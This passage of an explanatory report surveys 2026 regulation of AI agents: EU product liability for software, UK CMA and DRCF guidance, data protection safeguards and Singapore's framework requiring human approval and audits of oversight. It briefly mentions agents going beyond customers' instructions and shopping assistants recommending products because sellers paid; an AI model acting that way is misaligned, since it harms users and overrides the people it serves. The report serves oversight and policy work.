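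The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, expressly including software, that are placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The damage can include the destruction of data, but not of data used for professional purposes. A family that loses its photos to a faulty agent might therefore have a claim, but a team that loses its budget template would not. Courts can also reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault. A manufacturer could try to cite the user's own click as evidence of fault, so on-screen guidance might give it a defence that direct action would not.

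### What regulators told businesses in 2026

Official guidance from 2026 mostly places responsibility on the organisation that provides or uses an agent. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an agent that deals with customers as they would be for an employee, even if another company built it. Breaches can cost up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. The CMA also expects a service that recommends deals to disclose how it ranks them and any links with suppliers. This is directly relevant to a shopping assistant that recommends a product because the seller has paid.

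The CMA's accompanying research, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), describes a hypothetical agent that manages a household's shopping and finances. The paper suggests safeguards including mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions, good records, and clear liability if the agent goes beyond the customer's instructions. It also warns that people who delegate for long periods may become less able to notice errors, which would make confirmation a weaker safeguard.

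The CMA belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), together with the UK's financial, communications and data protection regulators. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) calls for clear thresholds at which an agent must seek human approval, and for businesses to help consumers understand what they have "consented to or delegated". It notes that an agent may compare offers, accept terms and pay too fast for the user to follow. The paper is meant to start a discussion and is not official policy. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports the forum's view that agents blur liability, consent and user control.

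UK data protection law already gives people special safeguards, such as a right to challenge the decision, when a significant decision about them is made without meaningful human involvement. If an employee approves every loan refusal an AI system proposes without considering any of them, the employer can't avoid those safeguards by pointing to the employee's clicks. The safeguards protect the person the decision is about, so they wouldn't help a user who carelessly approved something against their own interests.

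Singapore has gone further in asking organisations to check whether approvals work. In January 2026, its government launched the regulator IMDA's voluntary framework for agents. The framework advises organisations to require human approval at significant points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit human oversight regularly. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* reports that the audits should check how effective the approvals are and be accompanied by automated monitoring. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the digital ministry, MDDI, links automation bias to systems that have performed reliably in the past, so the risk can grow as agents improve.

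An employer could run such an audit by planting requests like those in Anthropic's study. A person using an assistant at home has no employer to do this. The assistant's maker could run the test and publish the results, but none of this guidance requires that.
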